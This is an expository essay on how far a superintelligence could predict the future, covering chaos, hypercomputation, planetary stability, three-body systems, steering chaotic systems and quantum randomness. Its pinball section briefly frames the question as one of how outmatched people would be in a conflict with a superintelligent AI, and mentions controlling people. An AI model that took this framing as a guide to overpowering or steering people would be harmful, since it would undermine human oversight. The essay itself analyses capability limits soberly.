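# How far a superintelligence could predict the future: the limits set by computation, measurement, chance and human reaction

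## What a perfect predictor would need

A system's predictability is how well a forecaster who knows something of its present state can work out its future. Astronomers date eclipses centuries ahead, but no one can reliably predict next week's lottery numbers, and weather forecasts are good for tomorrow and poor for next month. Prediction can fail because some systems magnify tiny measurement errors, some processes seem to involve real chance, some questions are beyond any computer, and people change their behaviour when they hear a forecast about themselves.

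A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive work. One claim is that such a system could predict events, including people's decisions, well enough to out-plan everyone and allow for any opponent's moves in advance. Whether it could depends on how much of the world's unpredictability comes from a lack of intelligence rather than from other sources.

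### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea of a perfect predictor its classic form in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing in it at one instant, and that could analyse it all. A physicist today would add the velocities. For this intelligence, "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers call this intelligence Laplace's demon.

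Laplace's model of prediction was astronomy, and his main example was a comet. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and he predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would pull it off course and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. It did so on 13 March, and Laplace counts the prediction as a success.

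Clairaut needed the right laws, a record of where the comet had been, and a great deal of arithmetic. The demon needs perfect versions of these: the true laws, the exact state of the system when the forecast starts (its initial conditions), and enough computation to work out the future from them. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, call these powers dynamical, observational and computational omniscience. A being with all three could predict the future with certainty if the world is deterministic, meaning that one present state allows only one future. If the world contains real chance, the demon could calculate only the probabilities of different futures, though it would get them exactly right.

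Laplace did not think people could come near this. He introduced the demon at the start of a book about probability, and *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, a 2026 blog post, even calls it a straw man, since his real subject was how to reason without such knowledge. *Laplace's Demon* (2014) recounts how later critics used chaos, quantum randomness and computational complexity to argue against the demon. Some have offered proofs that no such predictor could exist.

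### What more computation could add

Computation is the one of the demon's powers in which a superintelligence would most obviously surpass people. The standard model of an ordinary computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on an endless tape. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* puts no limit on time or memory, so some calculations count as possible even though they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

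Even this machine cannot answer some questions. The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a year may stop later or never. Turing proved that no Turing machine can answer correctly for every program.

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that solves problems no Turing machine can solve. Turing described the first one in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), where he gave an ordinary machine access to an "oracle" that answers certain questions about whole numbers in a single step. He did not explain how the oracle worked, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". The standard version today is the halting oracle, which correctly answers every instance of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will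 ever stop. Mathematicians could use it to settle Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since the eighteenth century, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program that searches for a counterexample will halt only if the conjecture is false, so a single query would be enough.

Ord's *Hypercomputation* surveys ten designs for hypercomputers, including a machine that does each step in half the time of the one before and so completes infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step took. He argues that whether a hypercomputer can be built depends on physics, not mathematics. No one has built one. A hypercomputer would also have limits, because a machine with a halting oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle.

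A halting oracle would help with forecasting less than it might seem, because it is valuable for questions without a deadline, about whether something will *ever* happen. A forecast for next Tuesday has a deadline, and an ordinary computer, given enough time, can finish a simulation that stops at Tuesday. The simulation is useful only if it finishes before Tuesday, so speed is still an advantage.

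Longley's *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon* makes a related point more carefully, separating a future that is fixed from one that someone can work out. The laws might permit only one course of events even if no procedure exists for finding it. For a system described by a finite list of numbers, such as planets moving under gravity, Longley finds little difference between the two. Ordinary computation can give the outcome to within any chosen margin if the starting state is known to within some smaller margin. One exception is three billiard balls colliding at exactly the same instant, where the classical theory does not determine what happens next. Fields that vary continuously through space also raise harder questions about what "computable" should mean. For the planets, though, a halting oracle would add nothing, and prediction is limited by how precisely the starting state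 is known.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

How much smaller the margin of error must be depends on whether the system is chaotic. In a chaotic system, which is still deterministic, tiny differences in initial conditions grow exponentially. Vastola (2020) considers a demon that knows Newton's laws but measures with finite precision, and points out that most deterministic systems of interacting particles are chaotic.

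Frigg and colleagues use a pond of fast-breeding fish as their example. Let $r$ be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and suppose that next week's value is always $4r(1-r)$. This rule involves no chance. Suppose one such pond starts 30.0% full and another starts 30.1% full. After one week they are at 84.0% and 84.2%. After four weeks they are at 2.2% and 1.8%, after seven at 87% and 77%, and after eight at 45% and 72%. By then, an initial count accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point no longer gives a useful estimate of the number of fish.

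The Lyapunov exponent, written $\lambda$, is the rate at which such small differences grow. An initial error $\delta$ becomes roughly $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$. In the pond $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, per week, which means that errors double each week on average. If $\Delta$ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays usable until $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$, and solving for $T$ gives

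$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

$T$ is the prediction horizon when $\Delta$ is so large that the forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics. With a stricter tolerance, the forecast is useful for less time. For the pond, an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1 give 6.6 weeks, and the two ponds above did drift more than 0.1 apart in week seven.

The length of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of $\Delta/\delta$. An instrument a thousand times more precise raises the ratio a thousandfold but its logarithm by only $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, so the forecast lasts $6.9/\lambda$ longer, whatever the precision was before. In the pond that is ten extra weeks, which extends the forecast from 6.6 weeks to 16.6. Each further thousandfold improvement adds another ten. To forecast a year ahead, the observer would need to know $r$ to about two parts in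 $10^{17}$, which is absurd for a pond, where the smallest possible change is one fish.

The formula is an idealisation. Its exponent is an average, and errors in a real system grow faster at some moments than at others. The formula also assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. This is the source of the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts.

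### Irreducible error and model error

A forecaster who cannot name the outcome can still give probabilities, and there is a standard way to score them. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and it becomes very large for someone who had all but ruled the outcome out. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, a preprint built on identities that he himself calls standard, writes the expected log loss as a sum:

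$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q] = H(Y \mid I) + \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)].$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $I$ is the forecaster's information, $q$ is the forecaster's set of probabilities and $p$ is the true set, given $I$. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid I)$ is the irreducible error, the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of $I$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the model error, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is never negative.

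A biased coin shows the sizes of irreducible error and model error. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time and the forecaster has no information about individual tosses. The irreducible error is then 0.88 bits per toss, using base-2 logarithms. A forecaster who knows the bias and says 70% scores that on average. One who assumes a fair coin scores 1.00, of which 0.12 is model error. One who exaggerates the bias and says 90% scores 1.10, which is worse than assuming a fair coin.

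More computation can reduce only the avoidable error, the 0.12 or 0.22 bits. A superintelligence could study the record of past tosses indefinitely and its expected error on the next toss would still be 0.88 bits. To do better, it would need new information, such as film of the coin leaving the thumb. If the film allowed a forecast that was right 95% of the time, the irreducible error would fall to 0.29 bits. Irreducible error is therefore relative to what the forecaster has been able to observe, and finer measurement can lower it.

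The same goes for the word "random". Laplace gives an example with three urns, A, B and C, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. For someone who knows no more than this, the chance that a ball drawn from C is black is one in three. It rises to one in two for someone who learns that A holds white balls, and to certainty for someone who learns that B does too, though the contents of C are the same throughout. Laplace thought that all chance was of this kind, and that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's.

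More computing power, like more knowledge, can make a random-looking sequence predictable. The digits of π look patternless to a reader who does not recognise them, yet a short program prints them. Ord gives the more extreme example of Chaitin's constant, a number whose digits encode which programs halt. No Turing machine can print those digits beyond some finite point, so they are random to any ordinary computer, but a machine with a halting oracle could print them all from a finite program. In cases like these, the forecaster has all the relevant information but has not worked out what follows from it. The loss is then entirely model error, and more computing power does help.

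More computing power does not help a forecaster who is using the wrong law, which is the other source of model error. Frigg and colleagues return to the pond and imagine two apprentices to the demon, both with unlimited computing power. The senior apprentice knows the true law but has slightly imprecise measurements. The freshman has the same measurements and uses $4r(1-r)$, while the true law contains a small extra term that never shifts the result by more than 0.005 in one week. Frigg and colleagues ran both laws forward from the same 1,024 possible densities. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but hardly at all after eight, when the freshman was treating what actually happened as very unlikely. This result comes from one starting point in a very simple system, although the paper also offers a general mathematical argument. Even a halting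 oracle would not have corrected the freshman's mistake, because he needed a better law. People find better laws by thinking hard about evidence, so a superintelligence might well gain a good deal here.

### Trajectory forecasts and statistical forecasts

The senior apprentice cannot predict how many fish there will be in week 40, but she can still give probabilities that are as informative as her measurements allow. These probabilities spread out as the weeks pass until they match the pond's long-run pattern, in which the pond is more than three-quarters full in one week out of three and less than 1% full in about one week out of sixteen. That pattern is as good a forecast for week 4,000 as for week 40.

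A trajectory forecast describes what will happen, and a statistical forecast describes how often each outcome would happen. Chaos limits how far ahead trajectory forecasts can be made, but it may not limit statistical forecasts if the forecaster has the right law for the system and that law does not change.

The value of information also does not always fade steadily as forecasts reach further ahead. Catt gives the example of a monthly series with a strong annual rhythm, in which today's data help with forecasts one to four months ahead and eleven to thirteen months ahead, but help little in between. A shopkeeper's December sales, for instance, may be a better guide to next December's sales than to June's.

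The kind of forecast needed depends on its use. An insurer can profit from statistical forecasts without knowing whose house will burn down. A commander who has to block one of two roads on a particular morning needs to know the trajectory, in this case which road the enemy will take. If the best available forecast gives a 60% chance of the northern road, blocking that road is his best choice, but he will still be in the wrong place 40% of the time.

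## A pinball, the planets and three black holes

A trajectory forecast can fail very quickly, even for a system whose laws are simple and perfectly known. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that any forecaster, however intelligent, would lose track of a ball bouncing between three discs after twelve bounces. He then argued that chaos limits how well anyone could play pinball, and critics attacked that argument much more than the calculation.

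### Twelve bounces

Heninger simplifies the pinball machine to three bumpers near the top. The bumpers are perfect circles of radius $R$, arranged in a triangle with a gap of at least $L$ between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball moves at a constant speed and bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived. The game involves no chance, and anyone who knew the ball's starting position and direction exactly could trace its path with a ruler and compass.

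Suppose a ball approaches a disc along a line that would pass a distance $b$ from the disc's centre. It strikes at an angle $\theta$ round from the head-on point, where $b = R\sin\theta$, and leaves at an angle $2\theta$ to the line along which it came. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance $db_0$ to one side, strikes slightly further round, by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$. The two paths were parallel before the bounce, and after it they diverge at an angle $2\,d\theta$. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disc, their separation is at least

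$$db_1 = 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0.$$

With discs of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the factor $2L/R$ is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five and $N$ bounces multiply it by at least $5^N$. Heninger starts with an error of $10^{-10}$ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom. Since $5^{12}$ is about 244 million, the error after 12 bounces is at least 2.4 cm, more than a disc's radius. A ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disc would miss it completely.

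The estimate overstates how far ahead the ball can be predicted, because it ignores $\cos\theta$ and treats the two paths as parallel again before each bounce. For a ball going straight back and forth between two of the discs, including the growing angle between the paths gives a factor of about 6.9 per bounce. A forecast that starts with atomic precision then lasts about ten bounces.

Better measurement extends the prediction, but only slowly. In the horizon formula, $\lambda$ is $\ln 5$ per bounce, so a start a million times more precise adds $\ln 10^6/\ln 5$, or about nine bounces. This requires knowing the ball's position to $10^{-16}$ metres, less than the width of a proton. The Planck length, about $1.6\times10^{-35}$ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect their present theories of space to break down. Knowing the starting position to within that length would give about 47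 bounces in all.

Heninger thinks quantum mechanics rules out knowing the ball's starting position more precisely than an atom's width, because fixing the position more tightly makes the velocity less certain. This is too strict for a steel ball of about 80 grams, where the trade-off limits prediction only at around $10^{-17}$ metres. A start that precise would allow about twenty bounces to be predicted. Atoms still matter in practice, because the surfaces of the ball and the discs are bumpy at the atomic scale and jiggle with heat. But the two limits differ by only about ten bounces, or half a second of play at a metre per second.

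More computation would not help predict a real ball's path. Each bounce uses up about 0.7 of a decimal digit of the starting position, so following an exactly specified ball for a thousand bounces takes some 700 digits of working precision, which a laptop can manage. But a real ball's starting position is known to only about ten digits, and the rest would be guesses. A halting oracle could also determine whether an idealised ball with a given exact start would ever leave the discs, but no player could supply the exact start.

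### The planets

Laplace took astronomy as his model of a predictable science. The planets' motions are predictable over a few thousand years, but over longer periods they behave like the pinball. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) describes how Laskar discovered this in the 1980s. Computers of the time could not follow the planets for long enough, so he wrote equations for the slow change in the shape and tilt of their orbits. These had 153,824 terms, and a computer could follow them in steps of 500 years. He found that the motion of the inner planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars) is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about five million years. This is $1/\lambda$, the time in which an error grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

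An error therefore grows about tenfold every ten million years. In Laskar's example, a 15-metre error in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the sun, after a hundred million. A forecaster who knew the Earth's starting position to within a Planck length could predict its path about half a billion years ahead. The sun has about five billion years left before it becomes a red giant, and predicting the Earth's path for that whole period would require knowing its starting position in metres to more than 400 decimal places.

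A forecaster of the solar system also needs to account for passing stars. Kaib and Raymond (2024), in *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, ran 100 simulated copies of the solar system backwards in time, with each body shifted along its orbit by up to 2 cm. They measured how long it took for the copies' values for the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit, or how far it departs from a circle, to spread by 10% of the average. With only the sun, the planets and Pluto, that took 77 million years. Adding five large asteroids cut it to 67 million, and adding passing stars as well cut it to 62 million.

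They also looked at the star HD 7977, which passed the sun about 2.8 million years ago. It most likely passed at about 13,200 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, where it made no visible difference. There is a 5% chance that it came within about 3,900 times that distance, which would shrink the horizon to 58 million years. A better measurement of the star's motion could settle how close it came, but thinking harder about the solar system would not.

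### Odds for the next five billion years

Beyond the horizon, astronomers make statistical forecasts. In August 2008 Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau began 2,501 simulations of the solar system on a new French supercomputer and ran them five billion years into the future. The size of Mercury's orbit at the start differed by only 0.38 mm between neighbouring runs, and all the runs were consistent with what astronomers knew. In the results, published in 2009, the planets carried on much as they do today in about 99% of the runs. In about 1%, Mercury's orbit stretched so much that the planet could hit Venus or the sun.

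The count depends on what one calls a disruption. Zeebe (2015), in *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit*, counts 20 runs (0.8%) in which Mercury's orbit became badly stretched. A news report, *Earth-Venus smash-up possible in 3.5 billion years* (2009), counted 25 severely disrupted runs. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) lists 16 collisions, nine of them between Mercury and Venus. In one run the disruption spread to all the inner planets after about 3.3 billion years, and Mars passed within 800 km of the Earth. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 slight variations of that run, and in 48 of them another planet hit the Earth.

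No conceivable measurement of Mercury would let an astronomer work out which of the 2,501 futures is ours. But a superintelligence could use more computing power to estimate the odds more precisely. Zeebe ran 1,600 simulations with starting positions 1.75 mm apart. Mercury hit Venus or the sun in ten of them, about 0.6%, and none of them disturbed the Earth's orbit. The difference between 0.6% and 0.8% could easily be due to chance. Zeebe estimates that estimating the figure to within a tenth of a percentage point would take more than 20,000 runs, and his 1,600 used about 1.7 million processor-core hours.

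He also found that the standard fast algorithm gave false results once Mercury's orbit became very elongated. In one run it made the orbit shrink suddenly, although a more careful method showed no such change. The error was too small to notice in the usual accuracy checks. Exact arithmetic and very small time steps would remove such errors.

Errors in the laws matter far more. When Laskar left out general relativity and used Newton's laws alone, the calculated chance of a collision within five billion years rose from about 1% to 60%, an error that even a hypercomputer could not have corrected. Mercury's orbit slowly turns in space, and so does Jupiter's. If the two turn at the same rate, Jupiter's small tugs add up and stretch Mercury's orbit. Relativity speeds up Mercury's turning from 5.15 to 5.58 seconds of arc a year, which takes it further from Jupiter's 4.25.

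Leaving out passing stars produces a smaller error of the same type. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) simulated 1,000 solar systems, each with its own random series of passing stars. Five lost at least one planet. They estimate that stars raise the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by 50–80%, and that the Earth has about a 0.2% chance of colliding with another planet or leaving the solar system.

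Some information also survives past the horizon. *AI can identify Solar System instability billions of years in advance* (2024) describes a machine-learning classifier, trained on simulated solar systems, that can identify those heading for a Mercury instability up to 3.5 billion years before it happens. That is more than thirty times as far ahead as anyone can forecast the planets' positions. The classifier only sorts simulated histories into more and less dangerous ones, and the researchers wanted it to help them focus computing time on rare events. Still, a forecaster who cares only whether Mercury survives can do better than a flat 1% estimate, because some starting points are riskier than others and the difference shows early.

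### Three black holes

The motion of two bodies orbiting each other under gravity is easy to predict, but adding a third usually makes it hard. Three bodies of similar mass typically make a long, tangled series of close passes before one flies off and leaves the other two orbiting each other. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, asked how much precision is needed to calculate these motions correctly.

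Their test relies on the fact that Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. They set up 1,212 different triangles of three equal masses at rest, let each collapse under gravity, and followed it until one body escaped. Then they reversed every velocity and ran the simulation for the same length of time. A correct calculation brings the three bodies back to where they started. If the bodies missed their starting positions by more than about one part in a thousand, the researchers repeated the run with a stricter error tolerance. The tolerances ranged from $10^{-6}$ down to $10^{-70}$, in a program that carries about 300 decimal digits. An average run took seven hours and the longest took a month.

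At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the systems failed to return. At $10^{-70}$ about 1% still failed. In between, the failing share $f$ followed a simple rule, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance:

$$\log_{10} f = 0.029\,\log_{10}\epsilon + 0.15.$$

The coefficient 0.029 is tiny. Halving the share of failures takes a tolerance about 24 billion times stricter.

Boekholt and colleagues applied the rule to three black holes, each with the mass of a million suns, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about $10^{51}$ Planck lengths, and the rule gives just under 5% for $\epsilon = 10^{-51}$. They call up to 5% of such triples fundamentally unpredictable, because running them backwards would need accuracy finer than the Planck length.

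The 5% applies to black holes that start with almost no sideways motion, as in the test, and Boekholt and colleagues expect the rule to differ for other starts. The conclusion also depends on an assumption that the simulations cannot establish, that nature has no detail finer than the Planck length that a forecaster could use. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) defends a similar assumption by citing string theory and some versions of quantum gravity, in which two places less than a Planck length apart cannot be told apart. Physicists have not confirmed any of these theories. Passing stars and gas would also disturb a real triple by far larger amounts, long before Planck-length differences mattered.

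Some three-body systems remain predictable. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compares simulations of a three-body system whose starting positions differ by as little as about 1/320 of a Planck length. Patches of chaotic and regular behaviour persist even at that scale. Inside a regular patch, a disturbance smaller than the Planck length does not change the outcome.

A hypercomputer given exact positions would solve all 1,212 cases, since the failures came from rounding and approximation. If positions have no meaning below the Planck length, no one could give it exact positions for the remaining 5% of black-hole triples. Statistical forecasts hardly need such precision. Boekholt and colleagues compared the triples' lifetimes computed at the loosest and strictest tolerances. Individual triples had very different lifetimes in the two sets, but a statistical test could not distinguish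 the overall distributions.

### Does unpredictability limit skill?

Heninger was interested in what pinball might imply about an arbitrarily intelligent player. If you cannot predict what will happen, he argues, you "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". A superintelligence with better cameras and a more precisely machined ball might beat people at forecasting the ball after eight bounces, but it would soon reach the same limit. AI Impacts, the research group that published his post, wanted to know how much room there is to improve on human ability. If people are already close to the best possible performance in many skills, they would be less outmatched in a conflict with a superintelligent AI.

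But some people are very good at pinball, as Heninger points out. He explains that professionals trap the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They keep it away from the bumpers, where its motion is chaotic.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, thought that this concession defeated the argument, because Heninger had proved something about a ball that no one touches and then drawn a conclusion about players, who hit it. Branwen says the best professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are tired. A player who wanted only a high score might also use a magnet, or open the cabinet and change the settings.

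More generally, he argues that control can replace prediction. A controller that reacts quickly needs only a short forecast, and one that can push hard can work with a poor forecast. His example is fusion reactors, where fast control systems that are not especially sophisticated hold extremely unstable hot plasma in place. He adds that the sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict also makes it easy to steer, because a small push in the right place has a large effect.

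*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online essay, also objects that if chaos made long-range planning impossible, it would do so for people as well, and people plan successfully all the time. To argue that chaos limits superintelligence, one would also have to claim that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, which the essay finds no good reason to believe. This is a fair point, but Heninger claimed only that planning has a limit, not that it is impossible. Chaos theory does not determine how far below that limit people are.

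### Steering instead of forecasting

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke published a method for controlling chaotic systems with small pushes. A chaotic system typically contains many repeating patterns that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These patterns are unstable, so the system never stays on one for long, but it eventually passes close to each of them. The controller waits until the system is near the chosen pattern, then makes a tiny adjustment to bring it back to that pattern. It then measures the system again and repeats the process.

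The fish pond whose level each week is $4r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the previous week's level, shows how this works. A pond exactly 75% full stays at 75%, because $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Any small departure roughly doubles every week and changes sign, so a pond at 76% goes to 73%, then to 79%, and soon wanders over its whole range. If the owner can change the factor 4 slightly, perhaps by altering the feed, raising it to 4.11 for one week brings a pond at 76% back to 75%. The owner has to wait for the pond to come within a percentage point of 75% by itself, which takes about two and a half years on average. After that, no adjustment needs to exceed about 3%.

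If the owner's count is off by a tenth of a percentage point, next week's level misses the target by about two tenths, and the next count corrects for that, so the misses do not build up. With the same count, the owner could forecast the level of a pond that no one adjusts only 6.6 weeks ahead, but can hold the pond near 75% indefinitely by adjusting it. The owner does not need to know the law for the whole pond, only how the level behaves near 75% and how it responds to the feed, and can estimate both from past records.

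The controller of a chaotic system loses information about it at a steady rate and has to replace it. The loss is one bit of information a week for the pond and about 2.3 bits per bounce for Heninger's ball. A camera that reports the ball's position after each bounce easily supplies that much, but the player cannot act on the reports because they cannot touch the ball while it is among the discs.

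Some unstable systems need no measurement at all. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down falls over at the slightest touch, but the physicist Pyotr Kapitza showed in 1951 that shaking its pivot rapidly up and down can keep it standing. The shaking pushes the rod alternately towards the upright position and away from it. The rod wobbles in time with the shaking and leans slightly further during the pushes towards upright, so those pushes win on average. The pendulum stays up if

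$$a^2\omega^2 > 2gl,$$

where $a$ is the distance the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, $\omega$ is the shaking rate in radians per second, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $l$ is the pendulum's length. For a 20 cm pendulum and a 1 cm shake, about 32 shakes a second are enough. No one needs to know which way the pendulum was about to fall. The upright pendulum is unstable rather than chaotic, but the online essay points out that fast vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, whose free swinging is chaotic.

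Branwen therefore has the stronger argument about skill. Heninger's limit holds for the task he set, keeping an untouched ball among the discs, and no amount of intelligence would raise it by much. It also applies to any bet that must be placed before a chaotic process starts and cannot be changed afterwards, but not to a player who can choose which part of the table to play on or intervene again before the error has grown.

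Controlling a system requires a sensor, a way to push the system, a reaction time shorter than the time errors take to grow, and no one else pushing in a different direction. AI Impacts allows that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable, but people can notice attempts to control them and resist. A system's sensitivity to small changes is not enough for control. Someone who could shift Mercury by a millimetre today would change which of Laskar and Gastineau's futures the solar system followed, but could not know whether the change had saved Mercury or doomed it. To steer the planet, they would have to monitor and correct its orbit for billions of years.

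## Random numbers from quantum experiments

In the pinball calculation, quantum uncertainty limited how well anyone could know a ball's starting position. That uncertainty might be real chance, or it might only reflect something physicists have not learned to measure. For example, a photon (a particle of light) has a 50% chance of passing through a filter set at 45 degrees to its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. Quantum theory gives this probability but does not predict whether a particular photon will pass. Laplace would have expected some hidden difference between the photons that pass and those that do not, and Albert Einstein also suspected that a fuller theory would remove the chance.

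If hidden differences between photons determine the results and a superintelligence could find them, it could predict the result for every photon. If there are no such differences, one bit of uncertainty per photon would remain, however much the superintelligence knew and however fast it calculated. Chaos can magnify quantum differences to a visible size, so the answer also affects how well it could predict larger systems.

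### Bell's test

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found that experiments could test one large class of hidden explanations. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, set out the simplest version. A source sends one photon of a pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who are far apart. Each has a measuring device with two settings, 0 and 1, and chooses between them freely for every photon. The result is always $+1$ or $-1$. After many pairs, Alice and Bob multiply their results together and average the products separately for each combination of settings. They then calculate

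$$S = \langle a_0b_0\rangle + \langle a_0b_1\rangle + \langle a_1b_0\rangle - \langle a_1b_1\rangle,$$

where $\langle a_0b_1\rangle$, for example, is the average product when Alice uses setting 0 and Bob uses setting 1.

Suppose each photon leaves the source with its results for both settings already fixed. Each pair then contributes $a_0(b_0+b_1) + a_1(b_0-b_1)$ to $S$. If $b_0$ and $b_1$ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is $2$ or $-2$. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is $2$ or $-2$. Every pair contributes $2$ or $-2$, so the average cannot exceed 2. This limit is the CHSH inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. It also holds if the photons start with fixed odds for each result instead of fixed results.

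Quantum theory allows a higher value. Physicists can prepare pairs of entangled photons, whose joint quantum state cannot be replaced by separate descriptions of each photon. With suitable settings, such a pair gives $S = 2\sqrt2$, about 2.83. In other words, if Alice and Bob try to get opposite results when both use setting 1 and matching results for the other three combinations, entangled photons succeed about 85% of the time, compared with at most 75% for instructions fixed at the source.

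The limit of 2 relies on two assumptions. One is locality, meaning that Alice's result does not depend on Bob's setting, or his on hers. The other is that the settings are unrelated to whatever the photons bring from the source. Experimenters can enforce locality by placing the stations so far apart, and measuring so quickly, that light could not carry information about one setting to the other station in time. Experiments published in 2015 did this while closing the other major loopholes, and still found values above the limit. No theory in which each photon follows local instructions set in advance can explain these results.

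An influence faster than light could still explain the correlations between distant measurements. In an experiment with photons sent over 18 km, any such influence would have had to travel at least about 10,000 times as fast as light. Del Santo and Gisin describe a theorem that if the influence had any finite speed, people could use it in experiments with three or four stations to send messages faster than light. No one has run that test yet, though it seems to be within reach.

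### Could a better theory predict more?

Even without a complete list of future results, a forecaster could use a partial clue, from the source or elsewhere, that raised the success rate from 50% to 75%. Colbeck and Renner (2010) argued in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* that no such clue can exist, whatever its physical form.

The proof uses a Bell test with many settings. Alice and Bob have $N$ settings each, arranged in a chain that alternates between hers and his, with each setting rotated slightly from the one before. Their results nearly always match when they use neighbouring settings, but nearly always differ when they use the two settings at the ends of the chain.

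Now suppose a clue makes $+1$ 75% likely at Alice's first setting. Bob's result at the next setting nearly always matches hers, so $+1$ must be about 75% likely there too, and so on along the chain. But at the last setting $+1$ must be only about 25% likely, because the result there is nearly always the opposite of Alice's first. The only way to avoid the contradiction is for the rare exceptions to add up to a large enough total. Quantum theory gives that total as

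$$I_N = 2N\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4N}\right),$$

and a forecaster with the clue can be right at most a fraction $(1+I_N)/2$ of the time. With ten settings each, that is 56%, and with a hundred it is 50.6%. The measurement at Alice's first setting is the same however long the chain is, so the limit for very long chains applies to it, and the clue is worthless.

Colbeck and Renner extend the result to any measurement on a system in a pure state, meaning one that quantum theory already describes as fully as it can. The outcomes of some measurements on such a system are certain, and no one can predict the rest better than the quantum probabilities allow. A superintelligence could still predict outcomes better than physicists who had described their equipment badly, but it could not improve on those probabilities.

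The theorem assumes that quantum theory is correct and that experimenters can choose their settings freely. Colbeck and Renner define a free choice as one that is unrelated to everything except events it could have influenced at the speed of light or slower, so it cannot be related to the clue or to the result at the other station. Without this assumption, Alice's odds given the clue might change with Bob's setting, and the argument along the chain would fail. Colbeck and Renner point out that a device able to guess experimenters' choices in advance could refute the assumption. A superintelligence that could predict a person's choices might not be able to predict the output of a physical random number generator, which modern Bell tests use to choose settings.

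Del Santo and Gisin report a dispute over this definition. Critics say it excludes some hidden-variable theories that respect ordinary free choice and do not allow faster-than-light signals. Defenders reply that Bell understood free choice in the same way. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) objects that Colbeck and Renner leave unclear what would count as an "extension" of quantum theory that keeps all its predictions. These are serious objections to the claim that quantum theory is complete, but they matter less for forecasting, because a forecaster can use only information that someone can obtain.

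### Determinism without prediction

Some physicists accept that chance is basic, as in the Copenhagen interpretation found in most textbooks. Others avoid that conclusion by rejecting one of Bell's assumptions.

In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm proposed in 1952, every particle always has an exact position, and a wave steers it. The exact positions determine every result, but the theory gives up locality, so the motion of one particle can depend on a distant one without delay. A demon that could see all the positions from outside the universe could predict everything. No one inside can, because an observer can know the positions beforehand only as probabilities, which match those of ordinary quantum theory. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì (1992), in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, derive this "absolute uncertainty" from the theory itself. Better instruments would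 not remove it, since they consist of particles that obey the same laws.

A long run of 50–50 quantum results almost certainly has no description much shorter than the run itself. Bohmian mechanics cannot generate such a sequence from its laws, so Landsman (2022) argues in *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic* that it needs an outside source of randomness to supply the particles' starting positions for each experiment. He uses a stronger notion of determinism than most people who work on these theories, and they can reply that no deterministic theory explains its own initial conditions. This disagreement makes no difference to what a forecaster could predict.

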